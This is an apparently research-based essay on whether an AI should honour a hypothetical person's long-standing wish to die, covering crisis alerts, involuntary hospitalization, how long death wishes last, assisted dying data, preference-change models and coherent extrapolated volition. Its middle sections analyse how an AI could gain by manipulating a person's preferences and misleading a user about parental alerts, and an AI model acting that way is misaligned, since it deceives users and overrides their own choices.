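Some services have a person call the user. *Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation* (Glasner, Michero and Stewart, 2026) tested this with Sona, a wellbeing chatbot. A clinician tried to contact a user when a questionnaire suggested suicidal thoughts or, in the study's second phase, when an AI system found signs of them in a conversation.

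The clinicians started responding about 11 minutes after an alert on average, but they reached only 25 of 81 people in the first phase and 73 of 172 in the second, after they added text messages. These participants had agreed to join a study and knew that someone might call, so strangers might be even harder to reach. The study had no comparison group and did not measure whether the calls improved anyone's health.

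#### Alerts to relatives

No parent received an alert when Common Sense Media tested ChatGPT for its October 2026 report. The testers created more than a dozen new accounts for invented teenagers, linked each to a parent's account, and explicitly discussed suicide, self-harm or eating disorders for between five minutes and an hour.

The testers did receive four alerts on accounts they had used for weeks. One account produced two alerts from 541 prompts that child psychiatrists had judged to call for a crisis resource. Those alerts arrived three hours and three days after the first serious disclosure. A second account, used after the launch of the teen version, produced two from 251 such prompts, both within an hour. Common Sense Media suspects that the system responds more to a history of worrying conversations than to the seriousness of a single one.

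OpenAI replied that alerts can work only after accounts have been linked for about three hours. Some of the new accounts had been linked for less time, so they were not a fair test, but others had been linked for longer. A few accounts can't establish how often alerts fail in general, but they do show that the lack of an alert doesn't mean a child is safe.

For adults, the main obstacle may be signing up for Trusted Contact, the ChatGPT feature that lets them name someone for OpenAI to alert. In NPR's *ChatGPT has a feature to help those in crisis* (2026), Chatterjee reports that neither she nor several other users had seen a notice about it. When a colleague asked ChatGPT's voice mode about the feature, the chatbot at first suggested she was thinking of another app. OpenAI told NPR that adoption was "good" but gave no numbers.

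Members of peer support groups for suicidal people told the psychologist Ursula Whiteside that they would like to choose a contact in advance, while they are thinking clearly. Another psychologist, Jennifer Lockman, doubts that people who have never told anyone about their suicidal thoughts would sign up, because they often believe they are a burden to others. The feature may therefore miss the people who most need somebody to know.

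#### Involuntary hospitalization

Hospitalizing people against their will is the closest thing today to the most forceful kind of intervention. Its effects are hard to measure because doctors hospitalize the people already in the most danger, so a higher death rate among them later wouldn't prove that the hospital made things worse.

In a 2025 study, the economists Emanuel, Bolotnyy and Welle compared similar people, some of whom were hospitalized and some released. They could do this because some doctors hospitalize people more readily than others, and which doctor a person sees is largely a matter of chance. Among people whom some doctors would have hospitalized and others would have released, hospitalization increased the risk of death by suicide or overdose in the following months.

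The result covers only these borderline cases, so it does not show that hospitals harm people whom every doctor would admit. It also might not apply to a superintelligence. If part of the harm comes from losing a job or a home, an AI could protect both while it kept someone safe. Harm from the loss of control itself would be harder to avoid, and Mara would lose control for centuries, not days.

#### Does fear of being reported keep people silent?

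In the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues, 21 percent of participants said they had turned to AI partly because they feared what might happen if they told a professional. One was the only person available to look after a husband with Alzheimer's disease and could not risk being hospitalized. A larger group, 62 percent, did not want to burden or worry anyone.

The researchers also asked people to rank replies to someone who says they are thinking of suicide. People without recent suicidal thoughts clearly preferred replies that provided crisis resources or handed the person over to a human. This preference was weaker among those with such thoughts, and almost disappeared among people with two or more signs of serious risk, whom an alert is meant to protect.

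These answers suggest that alerts would make some people stop confiding in chatbots, but nobody has measured how many. Whether that harm would outweigh the benefits of alerts depends on how much good the conversations do. Suppose 100 suicidal people would confide in a chatbot that never alerts anyone, talking does each of them 2 points of good, and an alert would add 1 more. Without alerts, the total is 200 points. With alerts, each person who still confides gains 3 points, so the total is higher only if fewer than a third of them stop confiding. If talking to the chatbot does no good, alerts are better however many people stop.

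The example leaves out the possibility that an alert could do harm. One of the invented teenagers in the Common Sense Media tests lived with an abusive father, and alerting a father like him could put a real child in danger.

A company could reassure users by hiding that it sends alerts, but users would feel betrayed when they found out. Common Sense Media found that ChatGPT told one test user, whose account was linked to a parent's, that it would not contact parents. Participants in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues ranked honesty about the limits of privacy above emotional warmth. An AI that ran Mara's whole world would have even more reason to be honest about those limits, since she would have nobody else to confide in.

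### What could a randomized trial answer?

A trial could test whether more suicidal users contact another person when a chatbot asks what makes it difficult to talk to someone and offers to help write a message to a friend. All users would get a supportive reply and crisis resources, since withholding these would be hard to defend, and half would also get the question and the offer. A week later, the researchers would ask users in both groups whether they had contacted a friend, relative, crisis line or doctor.

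If 10 percent of people did so after the standard reply and 13 percent after the longer one, a trial would need about 1,800 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That is a tiny fraction of the people who discuss suicide with ChatGPT every week. The researchers would need participants' consent and an independent board that could stop the trial if one group did badly.

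Measuring deaths would be far harder. If 1 in 1,000 participants would otherwise die during the study, and the new reply prevented a fifth of those deaths, the trial would need about 350,000 people in each group. A company as large as OpenAI could find that many people, but it would also have to find out who had died, and it couldn't infer that from a user's silence.

A similar trial could compare chatbots that send alerts with chatbots that don't. Researchers would have to tell participants about the alerts before they confided anything, and then include everyone in the results. If they counted only the people who triggered an alert, they would miss anyone who said nothing because the alerts frightened them.

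If researchers judge a trial only by deaths, they count every survival as a success, even when it results from a mistaken refusal. They could partly correct this by asking participants a year later whether they were glad that someone had intervened. Many people who had been through a crisis might say yes, but Mara is still asking to die after ten years.

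## Does a wish to die usually pass, and would that make the request an error?

Most people who attempt suicide and survive do not later die by suicide, which is a strong reason to stop an attempt. It's a weaker reason to refuse Mara, who has been asking for ten years. To apply it to her, the AI would have to know how often a wish that has lasted that long still passes, and whether a wish that passes was a mistake.

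### How long does a suicidal crisis last?

In 1978 Richard Seiden of the University of California, Berkeley, published a follow-up of 515 people who had been restrained during a suicide attempt, many of them decades earlier. About 94 percent were still alive or had died of natural causes. This is good evidence that most people who are stopped don't go on to kill themselves another way. But Seiden counted only deaths, so his study doesn't show how many of them stopped wanting to die.

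Hospital studies show a similar pattern. About one in six people treated for self-harm do it again within a year, and about one in four within several years. Between 1 in 200 and 1 in 40 die by suicide in the first year, and around 1 in 15 have done so after nine years or more. The risk is highest soon after the attempt, but *Completed Suicide After a Suicide Attempt*, a 37-year follow-up, concludes that some added risk remains throughout adult life. A crisis can therefore return after it has passed.

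A crisis can also develop very fast. Deisenhammer, Ing and colleagues (2009), in *The Duration of the Suicidal Process*, interviewed 82 patients at an Austrian psychiatric hospital within three days of a suicide attempt. Forty-eight percent said that their first thought of suicide in that episode came ten minutes or less before the attempt. Those who took longer had a stronger intent to die. Two-thirds of the patients had attempted suicide before, so most had probably thought about it before that episode.

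In *Duration of suicide process among suicide attempters*, Kattimani, Sarkar and colleagues found a median of 30 minutes between thought and attempt among patients in India. About a quarter took more than two hours, and these patients were more likely to have a mood disorder and to have seen a health professional recently. Both studies rely on survivors' memories, and they measure how quickly a thought became an act, not how long the wish would have lasted if someone had stepped in.

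Researchers track the wish itself by asking people to rate their suicidal thoughts on a phone several times a day. *Don't Miss the Moment*, a review of 23 such studies, concludes that the thoughts vary a great deal over time. In *Digital phenotypes of real‐time suicidal ideation*, 54 people who had recently attempted suicide gave four ratings a day for 28 days. About a third of the ratings differed from the one before by at least one standard deviation, a large change within hours. Wichelhaus, Schreiber and colleagues (2026) warn in *Temporal Dynamics of Internal vs External Entrapment in Suicidal Ideation* that even ratings taken several hours apart can miss rapid changes.

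However, a suicidal thought that passes may come back. According to *Do Feelings of Defeat and Entrapment Change over Time?*, an earlier study found that changes within the same person explained only 25 percent of the variation in passive suicidal thoughts, such as wishing not to wake up, and 36 percent of the variation in active ones. The rest came from differences between people. People differ in how often they usually think of suicide, and each person's thoughts rise and fall around their own usual level. If the AI asked Mara on a good afternoon and she said she was happy to be alive, it would know how she felt that afternoon, but it would need many more answers to learn her usual level.

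### Do more considered wishes last longer?

Some research covers people who were not in the middle of an attempt. *The ‘Wish to Die’ in later life* (Briggs, Ward and Kenny, 2021) used a survey of 8,174 people in Ireland who were at least 50 and lived at home. In the first round, 279 of them said they had felt in the past month that they would rather be dead. Two years later, the researchers had lost touch with 57 of these people. Of the other 222, 160 (72 percent) no longer reported the wish. The share who no longer reported it after two years was also 72 percent when the researchers included people who first reported the wish in the second round.

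Between 22 and 43 percent of the original group kept the wish to die, depending on how many of the 57 missing people still had it. About a quarter of those whose wish had gone by the second round reported it again in a later round. The survey covered only one month in every two years, so it would have missed many shorter returns.

The wish to die was closely linked to depression and loneliness. Among people whose wish passed, the share who felt lonely fell from 59 to 40 percent, and depressive symptoms became much less common. Among those who kept the wish, loneliness (81 to 79 percent) and depression barely changed. The survey can't show whether feeling better ended the wish or losing the wish made people feel better. Fewer than one in ten of those who wanted to die had received counseling, so many had probably had little help.

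#### People who are dying

Chochinov and colleagues (1999), in *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*, repeatedly asked patients in a Canadian palliative care unit to rate their will to live on a 100-point scale. The median change was under 10 points, whether the ratings were hours or weeks apart. But each patient's largest change averaged 33 points over 12 hours and 68 points over 30 days. The largest of many changes makes patients look less stable than they usually are. Even so, a doctor who asked on the wrong day could have got a very different answer from the patient's usual one.

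Anxiety and depression were the better predictors of these ratings at first, but breathlessness became the better predictor as death approached. The study provides little evidence about the sickest patients, because only 168 of the 585 people admitted were clear-headed and strong enough to take part, according to Relias Media's commentary *Will to Live in the Terminally Ill*. A low will to live is also not the same as a request to die.

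Oregon has better data on actual requests. Its assisted dying law covers adults whom doctors expect to die within six months. According to the Oregon Health Authority's *Oregon Death with Dignity Act 2025 Data Summary* (2026), 637 people received a prescription in 2025. By late January 2026, 358 of them had used it and 100 had died of other causes without using it. The state did not yet know whether the remaining 179 had used theirs. Since the law passed in 1997, 67 percent of people who received a prescription have used it.

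An unused prescription doesn't prove that someone changed their mind, because they may have died or become too ill before they could use it, or may only have wanted the reassurance of having it. Nor does using a prescription prove that the wish to die would have lasted. Among those who used one and died in 2025, the median time from first request to death was 24 days, so for most of them the data cover less than a month, though at least one person died almost seven years after first asking.

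#### Psychiatric requests in Belgium

In Belgium, people who are not close to death can also ask for euthanasia, including for psychological suffering. *Ghent University Hospital's protocol regarding the procedure concerning euthanasia and psychological suffering* sets out the legal conditions. The suffering must be constant, unbearable and impossible to relieve, and it must come from a serious and incurable condition. The person must wait a month after a written request and see at least two other physicians, one of them a psychiatrist.

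The psychiatrist Lieve Thienpont and colleagues studied 100 psychiatric patients who had requested euthanasia. HealthDay's *Psychiatric Woes Often Drive Euthanasia Requests in Belgium* reports that doctors approved 48 requests and carried out 35. Eight people cancelled or postponed the procedure because having the option gave them enough peace of mind to go on living. By the end of 2012, 43 of the 100 had died, six of them by suicide.

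In those eight cases, approval seems to have weakened the wish, or at least its urgency. An AI that refused everyone would never see this happen, and might conclude that settled requests hardly ever lapse. Its refusals might also make requests last longer, if people kept asking because they felt trapped. Eight people without a comparison group can't show how common this is, and someone who postpones may still go ahead later.

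### Why one average would mislead

An average across these studies would depend mainly on how many people of each kind they happened to include, so it would be a poor basis for saying that most wishes to die pass.

Suppose 900 people are in a sudden crisis and 100 have thought about dying for years. A year later, 95 percent of the first group and 20 percent of the second no longer want to die. Overall, the wish has passed for 875 of the 1,000 people, or 87.5 percent. If the AI used that figure for everyone, it would underestimate the chance that someone in a crisis will change their mind and badly overestimate the chance that someone like Mara will.

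Studies that begin with a survived attempt leave out everyone who died the first time. That group is large, since only about 40 percent of people who die by suicide had attempted it before, according to Harvard School of Public Health's *Attempters’ Longterm Survival*. Survivors may also have recovered partly because someone stopped or treated them, so their wish to die might have lasted longer if they had been left alone.

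People who apply for assisted dying but whose wish to die passes quickly tend to drop out before they complete the application. Those who complete it may die soon afterwards, and then nobody can find out whether their wish would have passed in the following year.

Studies of older adults differ on how common death wishes are. *Understanding death wishes in later life*, a review of this research, attributes much of the variation to how studies define these wishes and what period they ask about. Definitions matter because a person who would "rather be dead" this month may have no intention of dying.

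None of the studies includes anyone like Mara. The closest are probably the older adults in Ireland, but many of them were ill, in pain or lonely, and none could expect another 1,400 years. An AI could learn from this research what to check, but not how likely her wish is to pass.

### What would ten years of requests show?

How long a wish has already lasted is evidence about how much longer it will last. Suppose 1,000 people ask to die. Fifty of them (5 percent) have a lasting wish that never lapses, and half of the remaining wishes lapse each year. After n years, the chance that a person who is still asking has a lasting wish is:

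0.05 / (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.5ⁿ)

After five years, about 30 of the 950 passing wishes are left alongside the 50 lasting ones. The chance that a remaining wish is a lasting one is therefore about 50 in 80, or 63 percent. After ten years, only one passing wish is likely to be left, and the chance is 98 percent. On the day Mara first asked, it was 5 percent.

These numbers are invented, but they happen to follow much the same pattern as the Irish survey. The table shows the share of people with a wish to die at the start of each two-year period who still had it at the end. It leaves out people the researchers lost touch with.

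| Period | Invented example | Irish survey |
|---|---|---|
| First two years | 29% | 28% (102 of 369) |
| Next two years | 38% | 40% (33 of 83) |
| Two years after that | 59% | 54% (7 of 13) |

In both columns, the longer people have had the wish, the more likely they are to keep it. We would expect this if some people's wishes last much longer than others'. It doesn't show that any of the wishes are permanent, because the figures could look the same for six years if all the wishes eventually lapsed, some quickly and others slowly. The last percentage also comes from only 13 people.

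The difference between a permanent wish and one that passes slowly matters a lot for Mara. If 10 percent of the passing wishes lapsed each year instead of half, about 331 of them would remain after ten years, and the chance that her wish was lasting would be only 13 percent. To interpret ten years of requests, the AI would need to know about the wishes that pass most slowly, and a six-year study provides little evidence about those.

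The calculation also assumes that the AI isn't prolonging the wish. If the AI had ignored a problem that Mara complained about every year, her continued wish to die might show only that the problem was still there.

### A lasting wish can be mistaken

The earlier decision rule uses the chance that Mara's request is sound. Even if the AI were 98 percent sure that her wish was lasting, it could be less sure that her request was sound, since a wish can last just because its cause does. So the AI should not put the 98 percent straight into the rule, where it would pass a threshold of 91 percent but not one of 99.

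An unnoticed illness could sustain a wish to die for decades. If such illnesses caused 40 percent of lasting wishes, only about 59 percent of the people still asking after ten years would have a lasting wish with another cause. Waiting another ten years would hardly change this figure, because the illnesses would still be there. The AI would have to look for the illness and offer treatment. A mistaken belief could also last. If Mara thought her family would be better off without her, she could keep believing it for a century unless somebody showed her it was false.

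An illness doesn't automatically make a request to die unsound, though. That depends on whether the illness has distorted the person's judgment or given them a good reason to want to die. Belgian law accepts that someone with a psychiatric condition may have such a reason if nothing can relieve their suffering.

#### A passing wish can be sound

A man in the last week of his life might struggle to breathe and ask his doctors to stop the treatment keeping him alive, then breathe more easily the next morning and want to go on. His first request may have been reasonable when he faced a week of suffocation, and he changed his mind when that prospect changed.

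His recovery shows that something better than death was available, and an AI should always look for such an alternative. But it doesn't show he reasoned badly. If nobody could have helped his breathing, the same wish might have lasted until he died, and waiting would only have added to his suffering.

People often change their minds about sound decisions. A woman who emigrates at 25 may wish at 60 that she had stayed, and we would not usually say that somebody should have stopped her. Later views are often better informed, but they can also come from tiredness, habit or fear.

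The better argument for waiting is that a person who acts on a passing wish to die loses years they would later have been glad to have. This gives an AI a strong reason to delay even if the person is thinking clearly. The strength of that reason depends on how much the person's future preferences should count against what they want now.

### Which Mara should the AI listen to?

Most methods for training an AI to follow human preferences assume that those preferences stay the same. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies what happens when they change, including when the AI itself changes them.

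In one example, Alice asks her AI assistant to help her eat well and to refuse any future requests for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget this and order fast food. The AI could also soothe her worries about her health until she ate badly without guilt. She would be satisfied, though the Alice who first asked for help might be horrified.

In their model, a person can be in different "cognitive states", which include moods, beliefs and preferences. Each state has its own way of scoring the AI's actions. The AI should take any course of action that is best by every score. If there isn't one, the problem is "normatively ambiguous", and somebody has to decide which state's score counts. Mara's case is clearly ambiguous, because the Mara who wants to die and a Mara who had come to love life again would score her death very differently.

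Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways to decide. The table applies them to Mara.

| Whose view counts | What the AI would probably do | Main problem |
|---|---|---|
| Hers at each moment | Change her mind, if enough happy years would follow | It has a reason to change people who are hard to satisfy. |
| Hers at the end | Change her mind and count her final approval | Her earlier objections count for nothing. |
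| Hers at the start | Refuse, if it learned her preferences when she was 20 | She can never outgrow them. |
| What it would have been without the AI's influence | Let her die, if she would have wanted this anyway | Without the AI, she would have died centuries ago. |
| Hers at each moment, but the AI may not influence it | Leave her mind alone and do what suits her as it develops | The AI may be unable to do much at all. |
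| Hers now, ignoring the future | Let her die the first time she asks | It treats someone in a brief crisis the same way. |
| One version of her that the designers trust most | Depends on the version | The designers have to choose it. |
| Every version she could become | Nothing that any version would think worse than inaction | Some version will object to almost anything. |

In the second-to-last option, the trusted version of Mara might be one who knew everything relevant and reasoned perfectly. The problem is then finding out what that version of her would want.

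#### Why the AI might prefer to change her mind

The first option gives the AI a reason to replace the Mara who wants to die with one who doesn't, even though it sounds the fairest because each Mara judges only the years she lives through.

Suppose each year in which she wants to die scores minus 10, each year in which she is glad to be alive scores 10, and death scores 0. Suppose also that the AI would need 50 years to persuade her to want to live. Those years would total minus 500 points, and 50 happy years would make up for them. With 80 years left, persuading her would score 200 points worse than letting her die. With 1,400 years left, it would score 13,000 points better. So a longer life gives the AI a stronger reason to try to change her mind, even though she might hate the first 50 years.

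Carroll and colleagues study simple cases with two sets of preferences, where an AI can permanently change a person's preferences from one set to the other. They prove that an AI that plans far enough ahead will always make the change if the person's average score afterward would be higher than the best the AI could achieve without it. Planning only a short way ahead avoids some of this influence, but it can encourage other kinds. For example, optimizing a website only for the next click encourages clickbait, even if readers later stop trusting the site.

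#### Holding her to an earlier wish

If the AI counts only Mara's original preferences, it gains nothing by making her easier to please, but it could hold her to a decision she made at 20, when she wanted to live forever. If it instead learned her preferences on the day she first asked to die, it could act on that request even after she had changed her mind.

The AI might also still influence her. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, although he would hate the life once he had it. An AI that served his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there. Similarly, an AI that served Mara's wishes at 20 could keep her alive in misery at 300 and count every extra year as a success.

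Under the last option in the table, the AI avoids these harms by acting only when every version of Mara would think the result at least as good as if it had done nothing. Carroll and colleagues call this unambiguous desirability, and they find that it often leaves the AI no choice but to do nothing. In Mara's case, doing nothing again means following whichever default the designers chose for her treatment.

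They conclude that all eight options either encourage influence that people may not want or make the AI too cautious to be useful, even assuming the AI knows exactly what the person's preferences are and how they will change. So even if a superintelligence could predict Mara perfectly, someone would still need to decide which of her preferences counted.

The model has no direct way to represent what people think about having their preferences changed, and that information could help. Mara could tell the AI that she welcomes treatment for depression but doesn't want it to make her content by dulling her memory or hiding facts from her. These wishes may be steadier than her wish to die, and the AI could follow them without first deciding whether her death would be a mistake.

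### Can later approval justify a refusal?

Many people who survive a suicide attempt are glad that they did. If Mara would one day thank the AI for refusing her, this looks like good evidence that the refusal was right. But she can only judge the refusal later if the AI keeps her alive, because people who die can't regret it or be glad of it.

This makes both regret and approval unreliable as tests. An AI that tried to minimize the number of people who regretted its decisions could grant every request to die, because none of those people would be alive to regret it. It could also refuse everyone and then try to change their minds, if its goal were to maximize the number who later thanked it.

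How survivors feel soon after a suicide attempt helps to predict whether they will later die by suicide. *Suicide Attempters' Reaction to Survival as a Risk Factor for Eventual Suicide* (2005) describes a study of 393 survivors, some of whom were glad to be alive, some ambivalent, and some who wished they had died. Over the next five to ten years, those who wished they had died were 2.5 times as likely to die by suicide as those who were glad.

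A survivor's doctors and relatives have limited influence over what that person comes to think. An AI that controlled Mara's surroundings for centuries would have far more. Suppose it refused 1,000 people's requests to die, and 50 years later 900 of them said they were glad. Suppose it also refused a similar group of 1,000 but left their opinions alone, and 600 of them said the same. The AI's influence would account for about 300 of the 900 approvals, and those 300 would be poor evidence that refusing was right. The other 600 would be better evidence, though some of those people might only have come to terms with a decision they couldn't change.

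Influence can also be good for people. A therapist who treats someone's depression changes what that person wants, and most patients would say that was the purpose of treatment. Carroll and colleagues show that the same mathematical problem can describe manipulation or welcome help, depending on the story attached to it. The AI therefore can't tell from the numbers alone whether Mara's later approval reflects recovery or manipulation.

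While Mara still wants to die, the AI could ask her what would convince her that a later change of mind was her own. If her change of mind met that test, her approval would count for much more. If she refused all attempts to change her mind and the AI went ahead anyway, her gratitude 50 years later would not show that the AI had been right.

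## Could a fully informed and rational person still choose to die?

To decide which of Mara's changing wishes counts, an AI could ask what she would want if she knew everything relevant and reasoned without mistakes. Philosophers proposed this test long before anyone considered using it in AI. It seems to respect Mara while protecting her from error, because the AI would refuse her wish only if a better-informed Mara would reject it too. But a better-informed Mara might agree that she should die, and the AI would then need to know whether to trust that answer.

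### Advice from a better-informed self

Getting what you want can be bad for you. Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, gives the example of a woman who desperately wants to marry her high school sweetheart and doesn't know they are incompatible. People can also fail to want what they would enjoy, like someone who has never tasted pineapple and has no wish to. Many philosophers therefore think a person's good depends on what they would want if they were fully informed.

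Richard Brandt asks what someone would choose if they made the best possible use of information. Peter Railton asks what a person, if fully informed and free of errors in reasoning, would want their actual self to want. Michael Smith uses a similar idea to explain what people have reason to do.

Railton's wording matters because an ideal self has different needs from the actual person. Muehlhauser and Williamson (2013), in *Ideal Advisor Theories and Personal CEV*, point out that someone who wants to see a film should look up the showtime, but a fully informed version of them already knows it and has no reason to look. We should therefore ask what the ideal self would advise the actual person to do.

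An AI that confused the two could make either kind of mistake with Mara. The ideal Mara might want another thousand years for herself because she enjoys mathematics the actual Mara will never understand. Or she might feel she has nothing left to learn and want to die, though the actual Mara could spend centuries happily learning what the ideal Mara already knows.

The philosopher David Enoch asks why anyone who thinks our desires determine what is good for us should correct those desires. We charge a watch's battery to keep it accurate, which makes sense because the time doesn't depend on the watch. If the time were whatever the watch showed, the watch could never be wrong. Correcting Mara's wishes likewise seems to assume that there is already a right answer about what is good for her, and an AI that knew this answer could ignore her wishes altogether.

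Sobel replies that information gives people a more accurate idea of what each option would be like. Someone comparing ice creams might cleanse their palate between flavors, even though their favorite still depends on their own taste. This is a good reason for the AI to correct Mara's picture of the next century, but no reason to change her tastes.

### Is the ideal self a good judge?

Sobel defends idealization against Enoch, but he had earlier attacked its most ambitious form. In *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, Sobel (1994) argues that it is unworkable to define a person's good by what they would prefer if fully informed. One of his objections is that an ideal self, used to a far better existence, might conclude that its limited actual self would be better off dead.

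Suppose a year of Mara's life is worth 6 points, a year of the ideal Mara's life is worth 100, and death is worth 0. Mara's life is worth living, but the ideal Mara might recoil from it because she compares it with her own life, which is worth 94 points more a year, instead of with death. People may make the same error when they judge life with severe brain damage only by what they would lose.

This would be a bad reason to let Mara die, because it has nothing to do with why she asked. It would apply equally to her neighbor, who loves life. Muehlhauser and Williamson note that death may sometimes be good for someone, and that Sobel objects only to an ideal self that recommends it out of bias.

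In a comment on the post, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky suggests how to remove the bias. People judge gains and losses from where they currently stand, and a loss typically hurts 2 to 2.5 times as much as an equal gain pleases. This makes their preferences inconsistent, so designers would have to convert them into judgments about outcomes anyway. The ideal self would also get an accurate model of how the actual person experiences life, so it would see Mara's 6 points as 6 points. Yudkowsky admits that extracting consistent values from a messy human mind is not trivial.

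Another commenter argues that the ideal self should advise the AI to raise Mara to the ideal self's level instead of letting her die. The AI should be able to do this, since it already had to work out what an improved Mara would be like. This answers Sobel only if Mara would accept the change, and she might think the resulting person was somebody else.

#### Would Mara care what the ideal self wants?

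The philosopher Connie Rosati argued in 1995 that what is good for a person must connect with what that person cares about. According to Norlin's 1995 review of her article, an ideal self may need feelings that the actual person lacks. For example, the ideal self has to empathize with friends to understand how they feel when someone keeps pointing out their faults. But the actual person may not care how the friends feel, and so may be unmoved by the ideal self's advice, just as someone who hates chocolate would be unmoved by an imaginary double who recommends chocolate pie.

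Rosati also doubted that an ideal self is possible. To know first-hand what both a sympathetic life and an indifferent life are like, that self would have to change so completely between them that it would have no personality of its own to choose with. Norlin thinks she shows that such a being is hard to imagine, but not that it is impossible. He adds that both her objections fail if "fully informed" means knowing everything the person is capable of knowing. For Mara, this would mean good information that she could understand, which an AI could give her.

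Beaulieu (1997) replies to Rosati that ideals are part of what motivates a person, so an ideal self can take them into account. If Mara wants to be someone who chooses when her life is complete, the AI can't discard that ideal just because it doesn't raise her wellbeing.

#### A parliament of Maras

A person may also have more than one ideal self. The one the AI derives from Mara at 50 might disagree with the one it derives from her at 300. Sobel argues that some lives can be judged only by living them. To compare such lives, an ideal self would have to live one, forget it, live the next, and finally recover all its memories, which might distort its judgment or drive it mad.

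Muehlhauser and Williamson suggest avoiding this with a parliament, an idea they take from Bostrom. The AI would simulate versions of Mara that start at different ages and develop in different ways, and let some of them vote and make trades. Suppose 60 versions slightly prefer that she live and 40 strongly prefer that she be free to die. A simple vote would keep her alive. With trading, the 40 might accept a 20-year wait in return for a promise that the AI would then let her die.

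The result depends on which simulated versions of Mara take part in the decision. If most of her possible lives would drive her insane, a random selection could let the insane versions decide. The simulations might also be detailed enough to count as people. In that case, deciding whether Mara may die could involve creating hundreds of people and then switching them off.

Muehlhauser and Williamson do not claim that the parliament solves the "better off dead" problem. They argue more broadly that a philosopher who defines a person's good needs the right answer in every case, while an AI needs only a reasonably accurate estimate. Gwern's *Against Utilitarianism* similarly objects that Sobel's argument requires a judge that never errs, which no moral system can provide. This is a good defense of using ideal selves for most decisions, but it is weaker for a death, because the AI couldn't correct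 its estimate afterward.

### What would humanity want for Mara?

*Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) applies a similar idea to everyone at once. Under coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), an AI would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up further together. It would act where those wishes agree. Yudkowsky meant CEV as a starting process that could replace itself with something better, and he was still revising the idea when he published it.

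In his simplest example, one of two boxes contains a diamond. Fred asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is there, but the diamond is in box B. Giving him box A would follow his decision but not his "volition", which is to have the diamond.

Yudkowsky measures how far an extrapolation goes by how hard it would be to explain to the person:

- **Short distance:** Mara would readily agree once she heard the explanation. For example, a doctor finds an illness that has been affecting her mood.
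- **Medium distance:** She would agree only after long education and argument.
- **Long distance:** She would find the conclusion incomprehensible.

He thinks a friend should go no further than the first. If Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, "that settles it", because people are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives. By this standard, a friend of Mara's would have deferred to her years ago.

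But Yudkowsky doesn't apply this rule to a superintelligence. He imagines a genie that warns Fred that his wish is dangerous and then grants it when Fred angrily insists. He sees little moral difference between granting the wish, even after a warning, and shooting Fred. An AI using CEV could therefore reject Mara's request even after she had heard and dismissed its reasons.

#### How much agreement would the AI need?

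Coherence gives strong, settled wishes more weight than weak or confused ones, so 10 percent of humanity with a strong wish could block a mild preference held by 60 percent. For instance, if the smaller group's wishes had a strength of 7 and the larger group's a strength of 1, multiplying each group's percentage by its strength would give totals of 70 and 60.

Yudkowsky also wants the AI to require less agreement to prevent something specific than to steer people towards a specific future. For example, if there is an 80 percent chance that our distant future selves will treasure cheesecake for reasons we can't understand, the AI shouldn't push people to eat cheesecake now, but it probably should stop them from destroying it all.

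Yudkowsky's rule seems to favor preventing Mara's death, which is specific, irreversible and open to later regret. But the rule could also count against the AI keeping her alive. Keeping one person alive for another week rules out very little, but keeping everyone alive for centuries, whatever they want, commits all of humanity to one particular future, and by Yudkowsky's reasoning that should need very wide agreement.

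He weakens these rules in a late passage of the text. He worries that they would make the starting process too hard to change, and treats them as possible features of the world that process might later create.

#### What if people disagree about suicide?

Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, a later description of CEV, notes that nearly everyone might want to avoid being turned into paperclips but never agree on the best pizza toppings. Suicide could fall between the two, because people might disagree about whether Mara should be free to die but agree on some safeguards.

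| What people would want if extrapolated | What the AI would probably do |
|---|---|
| Nearly all want it to grant settled requests | Let Mara die, and perhaps help her |
| Nearly all want it to prevent such deaths | Keep her alive, though she objects |
| They agree only on safeguards, such as a check for illness and a year's wait | Apply the safeguards and go no further |
| They agree on nothing | Neither help her nor force her to live |

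In the last case, Yudkowsky thinks the AI should accept that humanity has no common wish and not invent one. The effect on Mara depends on who is already protecting her. If human doctors and courts prevent suicide, their rules stay in place, because the AI has no mandate to abolish them. If the AI itself is treating her, each further treatment is an action it has no mandate to take, so it would have to stop when she refused, unless people agreed that existing treatment should continue.

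Designers could get the opposite result by calling continued treatment "the status quo", so CEV doesn't spare them the choice of a default.

If humanity did agree that Mara must live, CEV would give her no right to refuse. Yudkowsky accepts that the majority could coerce an individual. He declines to build in a list of rights because he expects that if he wrote down ten, he would get at least three wrong. He also argues that a process based on everyone's wishes could later let each person rule their own life, while one that started with individuals could never become collective. He suggests a "Last Judge", a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can stop the AI.

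Yudkowsky says he wants to avoid worlds like those of "With Folded Hands" and *The Metamorphosis of Prime Intellect*. Coherent extrapolated volition would avoid them only if people, once they knew more, still valued liberty enough to let others make bad choices.

### Can suicide be rational?

CEV and ideal selves could support Mara's request only if it is possible to choose death rationally. Some philosophers deny this because nobody knows what being dead is like, so nobody can compare it with being alive. Brandt argues in *The Morality and Rationality of Suicide* (1975) that people can choose death rationally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes his argument that a person considering suicide is choosing between "future world-courses" that differ in when the person dies. Mara would compare a life of 300 years with one of perhaps 1,700. Both are lives, so she doesn't need to know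 what being dead is like.

Cowley's *Suicide is Neither Rational nor Irrational* (2006) objects that we call actions rational because of how they fit into a person's future, and someone who dies has none. Even if this is right, it doesn't give an AI grounds to refuse Mara's request, because it also means the request can't be irrational.

The philosopher Margaret Battin sets out five conditions for a rational suicide. The person must be able to reason about causes and consequences, have a realistic view of the world, and have enough information. Dying must also let them avoid future harm and fit their most fundamental interests and commitments. Mara could easily meet the first three conditions. Since she is healthy, the AI would probably question whether she meets the fourth, which depends on whether a life she doesn't want counts as a harm.

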